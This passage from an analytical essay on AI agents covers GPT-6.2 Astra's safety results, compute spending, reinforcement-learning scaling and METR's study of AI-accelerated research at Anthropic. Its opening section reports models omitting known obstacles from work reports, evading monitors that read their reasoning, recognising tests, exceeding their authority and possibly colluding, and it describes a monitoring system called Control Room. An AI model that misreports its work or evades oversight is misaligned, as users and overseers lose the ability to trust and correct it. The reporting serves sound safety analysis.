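The replacement does not seem to have solved the problem. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety document for the model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended, particularly when working as an agent. GPT-6 Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs, so matching it is a modest standard. The new model also showed more signs of recognizing tests, which makes equal scores less reassuring. Mowshowitz takes the equal scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing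 ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. If the clinic's agent could not load a patient's kidney tests, it might send the renewal and report only that it had finished. A doctor who reviewed the report that night would have no reason to look further. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

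OpenAI built a central system called Control Room before it expanded its own use of the model. Control Room monitors agents' tasks and can stop them, but it does not approve each action. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A system that also watches actions would be harder to evade.

So far the pauses have caused little delay. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, even a complete halt of 11 days would delay progress by about a tenth of a doubling. A longer, coordinated slowdown would matter more. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have said it would make sense to pace development. But Bloomberg describes a heated contest between them for business customers, with Anthropic about to go public and OpenAI raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so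 voluntary restraint is likely to be brief unless governments or competitors join in.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. King Charles called a summit on AI safety at Buckingham Palace for 4 December, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

A slower pace would delay more capable agents, but it might not delay unsupervised use by as much. If new versions came once a year instead of every few months, the clinic could finish its 300-day trial before the supplier replaced the model, and regulators and insurers would have more time to study each version.

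### What a list of incidents cannot show

The number of known incidents depends heavily on who looks for them. OpenAI notified over 100 organizations because it reviewed its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face attack. A company that never searches its records has nothing to report and may appear safer than one that searches. The number can also rise because companies run more agents. If agents do ten times as many tasks and exceed their authority half as often per task, there will still be five times as many incidents.

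A list of incidents also leaves out agents that had the same opportunity and did nothing wrong. The two AISI studies counted every run, but they cover only hacking tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent breaks limits while handling prescriptions, invoices or travel bookings.

The cause also often remains unclear. METR has called for deeper investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training had reinforced the behavior, according to The Decoder. Each investigation could take weeks or months. Without one, a developer may fix the security flaw an agent used but not address why the agent looked for a flaw.

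Some incidents may not belong on this list. In late November, an AI-powered attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions cut millions of people off from online benefit services for days. By 2 December, the government had not said who was responsible. If a person directed the attack, the agent did what its user wanted, and stricter obedience would not have prevented it.

A clinic could collect better evidence about its own agent. While doctors still approve every renewal, the scaffold could record each blocked attempt by the agent to open a record or use a tool outside its permissions. The number of blocked attempts per renewal would give a rate for the clinic's own work, with its own safeguards on. Like Waymo's minor crashes, blocked attempts would probably provide evidence sooner than injuries would.

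## Investment, computing power and training methods

The safety pauses of 2026 delayed a few companies by days or weeks. Investment affects the pace of progress much more, because developers improve agents largely by using more computing power. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $730 billion on buildings and equipment this year, much of it for AI. How soon agents can work unsupervised depends partly on how long this spending can keep growing and on whether more computing power makes agents dependable or only more capable.

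### From money to ability

A company that wants more compute buys chips and servers, and the buildings, cooling and electricity to run them. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Alphabet, Google's parent, put about 65% of its technical investment last quarter into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went into data centers, which last between seven and 40 years.

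AI developers use compute in four main ways:

- In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge.
- In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and learns from its successes and failures.
- In experiments, researchers try out new methods on a small scale before risking a large training run on them.
- In inference, the finished model works for users. It can use extra compute to reason for longer or try several approaches.

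Training the next model and answering users compete for the same chips, because a chip can't do both at once. Google's models now process almost 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, four times as many as a year ago, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

### Training on problems a computer can check

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing software. The developer collects thousands of faulty programs, each with automatic tests that only a correct repair should pass. The model attempts each repair 16 times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

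In a common version of the method, the training software then subtracts the group's average from each score. If four of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in the successful attempts slightly more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats over many problems.

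Through reinforcement learning (RL), a model can discover methods that no person showed it. But it learns little from each attempt, because it may write thousands of words and receive only a pass or a fail. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

Judgment is harder to train because no ordinary program can mark it. For the clinic's agent, experts could write a marking scheme and another model could apply it. The scheme might give points for asking about pregnancy and for opening the latest kidney tests. The agent then learns what the scheme covers, but it may also learn to write answers that score well even when its judgment is poor.

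The method also becomes less efficient as an agent becomes more reliable. If all 16 attempts in a group succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. For an agent that succeeds 99.99% of the time, only about one group in 625 contains a failure. With each further nine of reliability, developers need roughly ten times as many attempts to get the same number of failures. This resembles the "march of nines" that Karpathy described at Tesla. Developers can find failures faster by choosing cases that the agent is likely to get wrong, but only if they know what those cases look like.

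### How much companies are spending

The four largest spenders invested $410 billion in capital projects in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). Their October guidance for 2026 totals $720 billion to $740 billion by Fitzgerald's count, almost 80% more. The table also includes free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital spending. Most of the figures come from Fitzgerald, but Amazon's and Microsoft's cash flows come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which repeats Financial Times reporting.

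| Company | Capital spending, July to September 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Guidance for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195 to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135 to $145 billion |

The quarter's total is $210 billion, or $207 billion in the Financial Times count, which uses a lower figure for Amazon. Amazon's figure in the table includes equipment it acquired through finance leases.

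The companies have signaled that spending will rise in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-center companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

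SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets, plans to increase investment in its Colossus data centers in Tennessee from $88 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027. Colossus already had 200,000 AI chips when xAI trained Grok 4 there in 2025. Some other large sites are years from opening. Meta will start leasing two data centers in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected combined cost of $41 billion, in 2028 and 2029.

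### What Anthropic's public offering revealed

AI developers rent much of their compute from these companies, so the spending pays off only if the developers' customers pay enough. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, is the clearest evidence of whether they do. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). As a share of revenue, those costs fell from 201% to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

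Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, but Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it rose only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. He expects growth to pick up again. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion over the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

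Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns today. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports seven contracts for computing capacity and equipment totaling $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel even if it doesn't need the capacity. A New York Times tally that includes conditional agreements reaches $807 billion over about ten years. Spread evenly, that would be about $81 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's rate of compute spending in early 2026.

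OpenAI's finances looked worse in 2025. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to press reports of its accounts summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those figures predate most of this year's growth in business use, so they are a poor guide to its current finances.

### A growth calculation

Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Researchers also keep finding methods that get the same result with less compute. Estimates of this algorithmic progress vary widely, but a range of threefold to sixfold a year is reasonable. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective compute, meaning how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model:

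5 × 3 = 15 times a year, or 5 × 6 = 30 times a year

If compute stopped growing, only the threefold to sixfold gain from better methods would remain. Because growth compounds, we compare the rates by their logarithms. Log 3 is 41% of log 15, and log 6 is 53% of log 30, so effective compute would grow about half as fast. If time horizons depend on effective compute in a regular way, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to between seven and nine months. The slowdown may be greater, because researchers need compute to test new methods and might find fewer of them.

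Compute would still grow if spending stayed flat. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. Adding 2025 and this year's plans gives a three-year total of about $1.39 trillion, most of it for equipment that will still be running next year. Another $730 billion in 2027 would increase the total by 53%, and the same amount in 2028 would increase it by a further 34%. Spending at Bank of America's high estimate would increase it by 84% in 2027. Newer chips also do more work per dollar, so compute should grow somewhat faster than these figures unless prices rise.

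Spending is growing much more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. The rest of that fivefold growth has to come from better chips, longer runs and a larger share of a developer's chips for each run. A developer can't keep increasing that share for long, because it also needs chips to serve its customers.

### Shortages of power, memory and cash

Companies can't always turn money into compute quickly. In April, Mint described shortages of memory chips, fiber-optic cabling, electric power, land for data centers and water for cooling chip factories. Shortages raise prices, so some of the extra spending adds no compute. If equipment prices rose 25% in a year when spending rose 78%, companies would get only 42% more equipment. Microsoft has lowered its spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

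Finance has also become a limit. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) argues that even these four profitable companies can no longer fund their investment from their own income. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is seeking $95 billion. Investors responded to the October results by cutting the four companies' combined value by about $900 billion. One reason is that Google's AI answers are reducing its search advertising revenue, which helps pay for the AI. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) found that growth was also slowing in Amazon's shops and advertising.

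Weaker companies could run short of credit first. Moody's, a credit-rating firm, warned in July that spending plans could threaten credit quality at six large data-center companies, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Its rival S&P had already cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk. But demand for computing capacity is still strong. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, and its data centers can't meet all the demand.

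Investors have also backed an AI developer directly. Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale came only three weeks after the October sell-off, so it is too early to conclude that funding is running out.

### Ord's argument for a slowdown

In October 2025, Ord argued that progress would slow even if companies kept spending, because they could expand reinforcement learning at low cost only while it was a tiny part of training. He compared OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Raising a score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80% took 100 times as much compute at inference or about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

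A 10,000-fold increase can be affordable if it starts from almost nothing. The table follows from his argument, with pre-training compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Total after another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 (9% more) |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 (82% more) |
| 1 | 2 | 11 (5.5 times as much) |
| 10 | 11 | 101 (9.2 times as much) |

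Ord thought Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025 and that other leading developers were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more affordable tenfold increase after GPT-5. After that, most improvement would have to come from letting models think for longer, which costs money with every use.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted on similar grounds that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. It reported growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to the slower pace once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so by that measure growth had not slowed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, eleven months after Ord's essay. Ord's explanation could still be right if the newer agents do better mainly by using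 more compute on each task, because a time horizon doesn't separate that from better training.

A commenter on the post noticed that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly after OpenAI's o3, as one would expect from Ord's argument. The 80% horizon estimated from OpenAI's work records also barely rose between March and October. But both estimates are noisy, and Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests that much of the difference between 50% and 80% horizons may not be real.

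The weakest part of Ord's argument is the assumption that future training will scale like the training behind a few OpenAI charts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. It fits S-shaped curves, on which performance rises with compute and then levels off, and finds that training recipes differ in where they level off. So more compute eventually achieves little with any one recipe, as Ord's argument suggests, but a better recipe can raise the ceiling. For high-stakes work, the ceiling may matter more than how quickly performance approaches it, because a recipe that levels off at 95% success will not reach 99.99% however much is spent on compute.

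### The price of a completed task

Ord expects the cost of using the best models to rise because each gain requires them to reason for longer. In one of his examples, a reasoning model used about 30 times as much text as the model it came from. More encouragingly, Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test.

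These findings are compatible because Ord is concerned with the newest level of ability, while Epoch measured the price of a level that models had already reached. Suppose a new agent needs 30 times as many tokens for a hard task, and the price of each token falls ninefold a year. A customer would pay 30 times as much as before at first, about three times as much after one year, and about a third as much after two. The main disagreement is over whether prices will keep falling this fast once the easy savings are gone. Meta expects to cut the cost of running its Muse agent more than tenfold in the next year, but this is a forecast by a company trying to reassure its investors.

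The price of a token is also a small part of what a completed task costs. If failures show up when someone checks the work, and the agent then tries again with the same chance of success, the average cost is

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose each attempt costs $5, having a person check the result costs $50, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. Each completed task then costs about $120. Halving the price of an attempt saves only about $5 per completed task. An agent that costs twice as much per attempt but succeeds 80% of the time brings the cost down to $75. This is a good reason for companies to pay for longer runs, and it may be why spending on inference keeps growing even as tokens get cheaper.

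Routine work has a tighter budget. Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $27 per task at its highest setting in Artificial Analysis's tests, while patients in Utah pay $4 for a prescription renewal. Running the model on a renewal should cost far less, because renewals are much shorter than the test tasks, but a clinic could not afford hours of reasoning about each one. Clinics would benefit more from falling prices for existing models than from a larger new model.

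### What more money could do for reliability

More spending has clearly helped agents do harder tasks. Its effect on reliability is less certain, because developers have to spend the money on different work to make agents more reliable.

Testing is the most straightforward use of computing power. Suppose a clinic runs its agent on 30,000 saved cases at 50 cents each. The computing costs $15,000. If a doctor earning $150 an hour needs five minutes to decide the right answer for each case, the answers cost $375,000. Cheaper computing would hardly change the total, but the clinic could reuse the answers to test later versions of the agent.

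Developers could also pay for a second model to check each action. If the agent makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 renewals and the checker catches 90% of them, only one gets through. But if the checker also wrongly stops 2% of the good renewals, nurses have to review about 200 false alarms to catch nine errors. They may start approving flagged renewals without much thought, which would undo part of the benefit. A 90% catch rate is also optimistic if the checker shares the agent's blind spots.

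Better training environments might help more, because they can teach an agent when not to act. Most checkable tasks reward the final result, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. In a simulated clinic, a developer could give one point for a correct renewal, no points for asking a doctor and minus 99 points for a dangerous renewal. An agent that is right with probability *p* then gains by acting only if

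*p* − 99 × (1 − *p*) > 0

which means *p* must be above 99%. For a threshold of 99.99%, the penalty has to be 9,999 points. The agent must still be able to tell a 99% case from a 99.99% case, and the Princeton tests found that agents are poor at recognizing which of their answers are wrong. Training with such penalties might improve this. It would also require simulated patients who resemble real ones, including those who forget to mention a new drug.

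Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the return on any of these investments. The curves used by Ord and by Khatri and colleagues show how compute raises average success, but no comparable public curve shows how much an extra million dollars of testing or checking lowers the rate of dangerous errors. The closest evidence is the Princeton group's finding that reliability improved only slightly on some tests during two years of record spending. That is discouraging, but developers spent most of the money on capability, so the finding does not show that spending on reliability would be wasted.

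### If funding fell

A sudden loss of confidence among investors would take time to affect agents. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, which raised another $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together these would cover about two and a half years of its commitments at $81 billion a year, even without revenue. Its contracts also require it to keep paying for most of the computing capacity, which would give its suppliers some protection. Companies that have borrowed more heavily would have to cut back sooner.

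The compute that companies have already installed would remain. After the telecoms crash of 2001, cheap fiber-optic cable helped a later generation of internet companies, and bankrupt data center operators might likewise rent out their chips cheaply. But chips lose value much faster than cable, so this would help for only a few years.

A long freeze in compute growth would matter more. If the odds of success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks kept improving at their recent pace, agents would take a little over five years to reach a 99.99% success rate. Without growth in compute, the odds would improve at only 41% to 53% of that pace, and reaching 99.99% would take ten to thirteen years. The comparison gives a sense of how much a funding crash could delay agents' ability to do difficult work reliably, but neither figure is a forecast.

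The delay would probably be shorter for narrow jobs such as renewing prescriptions. Existing models may already be capable enough for them. If so, clinics mainly need better safeguards, evidence and permission, which cost far less than a new generation of data centers. A crash could still bankrupt a clinic's supplier in the middle of a trial. The clinic would then have to start collecting its 30,000 renewals again, unless another company kept the same model running.

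## How much AI speeds up AI research

AI developers also use their own agents to build the next generation of models. If this makes research faster, dates projected from past trends are too late. Suppose agents still need improvements that would have taken four years at the pace of 2024 and 2025. At twice that pace, developers would need two years. If the pace also kept doubling every year, they would need about 15 months.

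METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months, already includes some of the speed-up from AI, because it is based partly on models that developers built with AI's help. Adding that speed-up to the trend would count it twice. Progress will outpace the trend only if research accelerates further.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free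 use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press) that METR's own team had some disagreements about the findings.

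The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The models gained about as much in one year as in the previous two.

### How a capability index works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. A very hard test shows almost no difference between weak models, and an easy one stops showing any once every model scores close to 100%. A capability index avoids this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale, using the item-response theory that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. If a model has ability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, the expected score is

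score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Old and new models don't have to take the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap to connect them.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 88%, one at 160 scores 98% and one at 170 scores 99.8%. The last ten points of ability add less than two percentage points to the score, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide that gain. Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly have this problem, so the estimate for its newest models depends on the few tests that are still hard enough.

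The scale also has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, which is informative only if a point represents about as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down. If points have become easier to gain, the index will rise faster even when research has not sped up.

### How firm the doubling is

METR's estimate depends on which models it includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it adds unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October.

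Mowshowitz accepts that, judging by the public models alone, Anthropic's models could have improved suddenly with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to the old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They certainly make it less likely, but a few months of additional data can't show whether the faster pace will last.

The estimated acceleration also depends on METR's other choices. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of doing the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny describes two possible explanations from METR for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, so part of the doubling would not be real. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so the comparison with rivals would understate Anthropic's progress.

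The period METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's growth during that period was a fifth below what it could normally have sustained, the true acceleration is about 1.5 instead of 1.9. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says that Anthropic had trailed other developers on the index and may have just caught up with the launch of Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its own index above Epoch's independent one.

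There are also reasons to think the estimate is too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. It also notes that Anthropic's index has sometimes grown more slowly than the real-world effects of Anthropic's models.

### How METR estimated AI's share

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, partly because it ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. Compute was the obvious alternative because, as Todd had pointed out, Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models and might be about five times as large. But METR saw Anthropic's records and is confident that compute did not start growing faster. This is one of the study's most valuable findings because outsiders could only guess at compute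 growth from prices.

Ruling out compute does not prove that AI caused the rest. Anthropic could have hired better researchers, collected better data or found a better training method without much help from Claude. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. People developed the first reasoning models, and that discovery could have sped up progress for years. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 but matter less now. Its interviews and staff surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they can't establish the 80% figure.

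The 80% figure, even if it is right, is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, that multiple would be about 1.2 if the overall pace had risen to 1.3, and about 2.1 if it had risen to 3.

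### Why a twelvefold gain does not mean twelvefold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much.

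People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. AI has improved greatly since then, and later results suggest a real gain, but its size is hard to measure. One programmer told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20, in case the trial made him do them without AI. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less helpful than it is.

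In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for using a small and poorly framed staff survey to support the reassuring conclusion that Claude was not close to automating research. The Slack polls support a more dramatic conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question behind an earlier fourfold productivity figure and how long people spent answering it. Without those details, readers can't tell whether employees meant that they wrote code faster, finished more projects or made more progress on the next model.

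An example shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose a researcher spends five days designing an experiment, writing code and studying the results, and the chips take another five days to run it. Suppose also that half of all progress comes from better methods and half from growth in training compute, close to the shares calculated earlier from Epoch's estimates.

| Change | Days per experiment | Pace of research | Pace of overall progress |
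|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Researcher works twice as fast | 7.5 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Researcher works 12 times as fast | 5.4 | 1.85 | 1.42 |
| Researcher works 12 times as fast and experiments need half the chip time | 2.9 | 3.43 | 2.21 |

Making the researcher twice as productive speeds up overall progress by only 17%, because experiments take as long to run on the chips as before and training compute grows no faster. Even making the researcher twelve times as productive falls well short of doubling the rate of progress. The researcher could plan several experiments at once, but the company would need more chips to run them all. To double the rate of progress, AI also has to save computing power, perhaps by catching a programming error before a five-day run or by predicting that an idea will fail. The last row shows that a twelvefold productivity gain and a doubled rate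 of progress can occur together, but only under favorable assumptions.

Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still informative. If coding was half of a researcher's work, and research needed coding and other work in fixed proportion, even instant coding could only have doubled the output of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI has also sped up the other work, or that people have found ways to replace some of it with code. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. His calculation assumes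 that a line of code is as useful now as it was before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, most of the eightfold increase disappears.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR got from the data to its conclusions, including the 80% figure.

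Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares when the report came out, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. The conclusion may still be right, but it would be much easier to trust if a second group could check the same data.

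METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capability, before METR had reached any conclusion.

The study still revealed more than Anthropic had told the public. In August the company stated in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, Benzinga (2026) reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and included a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It concluded that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration, according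 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it matters under Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it might meet that threshold "imminently". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks it already has. She works at the nonprofit METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early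 warning threshold.

### People still run the research

For now, Anthropic's researchers mostly use Claude as an assistant. METR found that AI working by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but employees described "signs of life", early results suggesting that it might soon.

Anthropic's automation index tracks the share of research and development work that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A person supervised all of this work, so the rise doesn't necessarily show more independence. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the work Claude led had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, and the rest went no faster, researchers would finish everything only 1.35 times as fast. Claude probably speeds up much of the remaining work too, which the index doesn't capture. The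 index could also rise without much effect on progress if Claude took over the least important tasks first.

Agents do best in research when they have a clear target and can measure their progress automatically. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Yet in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the best agent gained only about 1.5%, and none kept up with human researchers on budgets above $3,300.

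The starting point probably explains much of this difference. There is more room for large gains in code that nobody has worked hard to improve than in a record that experts have pursued for months. A leading AI company's main training methods are more like the record. METR tested older models than the ones behind Anthropic's latest acceleration, so today's agents may do better, but its result fits the interviews. AI can do much of the surrounding work, but people still find most of the important new ideas.

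### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Better AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. Each round may bring a smaller gain than the one before, so this loop doesn't necessarily lead to an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

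Suppose a 1% improvement in AI makes research 0.8% more productive, and research that is 1% more productive makes AI 0.5% better. Multiplying the two gives 0.4, so a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last, and the acceleration would sustain itself. Compute shortages reduce the 0.8, and the 0.5 falls if new ideas get harder to find.

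In a rough calculation with existing data, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues found that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger. METR's finding does not contradict this, because a doubled pace can come from feedback that eventually runs out. With a product of 0.5, the loop would double any initial improvement and then level off. The paper came out in September, before METR had finished its study of Anthropic.

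The pace of this feedback loop depends on its delay as well as its strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research. After training a model, a company has to test it, secure it and teach its staff to use it well. If each round takes six months, even a gain that grows by 20% per round needs almost two years to double. The security checks that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack probably lengthen this delay, while agents that help with testing could shorten it.

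METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in methods, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic shared more information, and it is not confident in its current view. Some forecasters moved their dates forward after the study anyway.

### Whether faster research will make agents dependable

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader work. Cunningham and colleagues say AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. That could happen because agents speed up research most when a computer can score the result quickly. Researchers can test a hundred ideas for improving a coding score in the time it takes to test one for improving clinical judgment.

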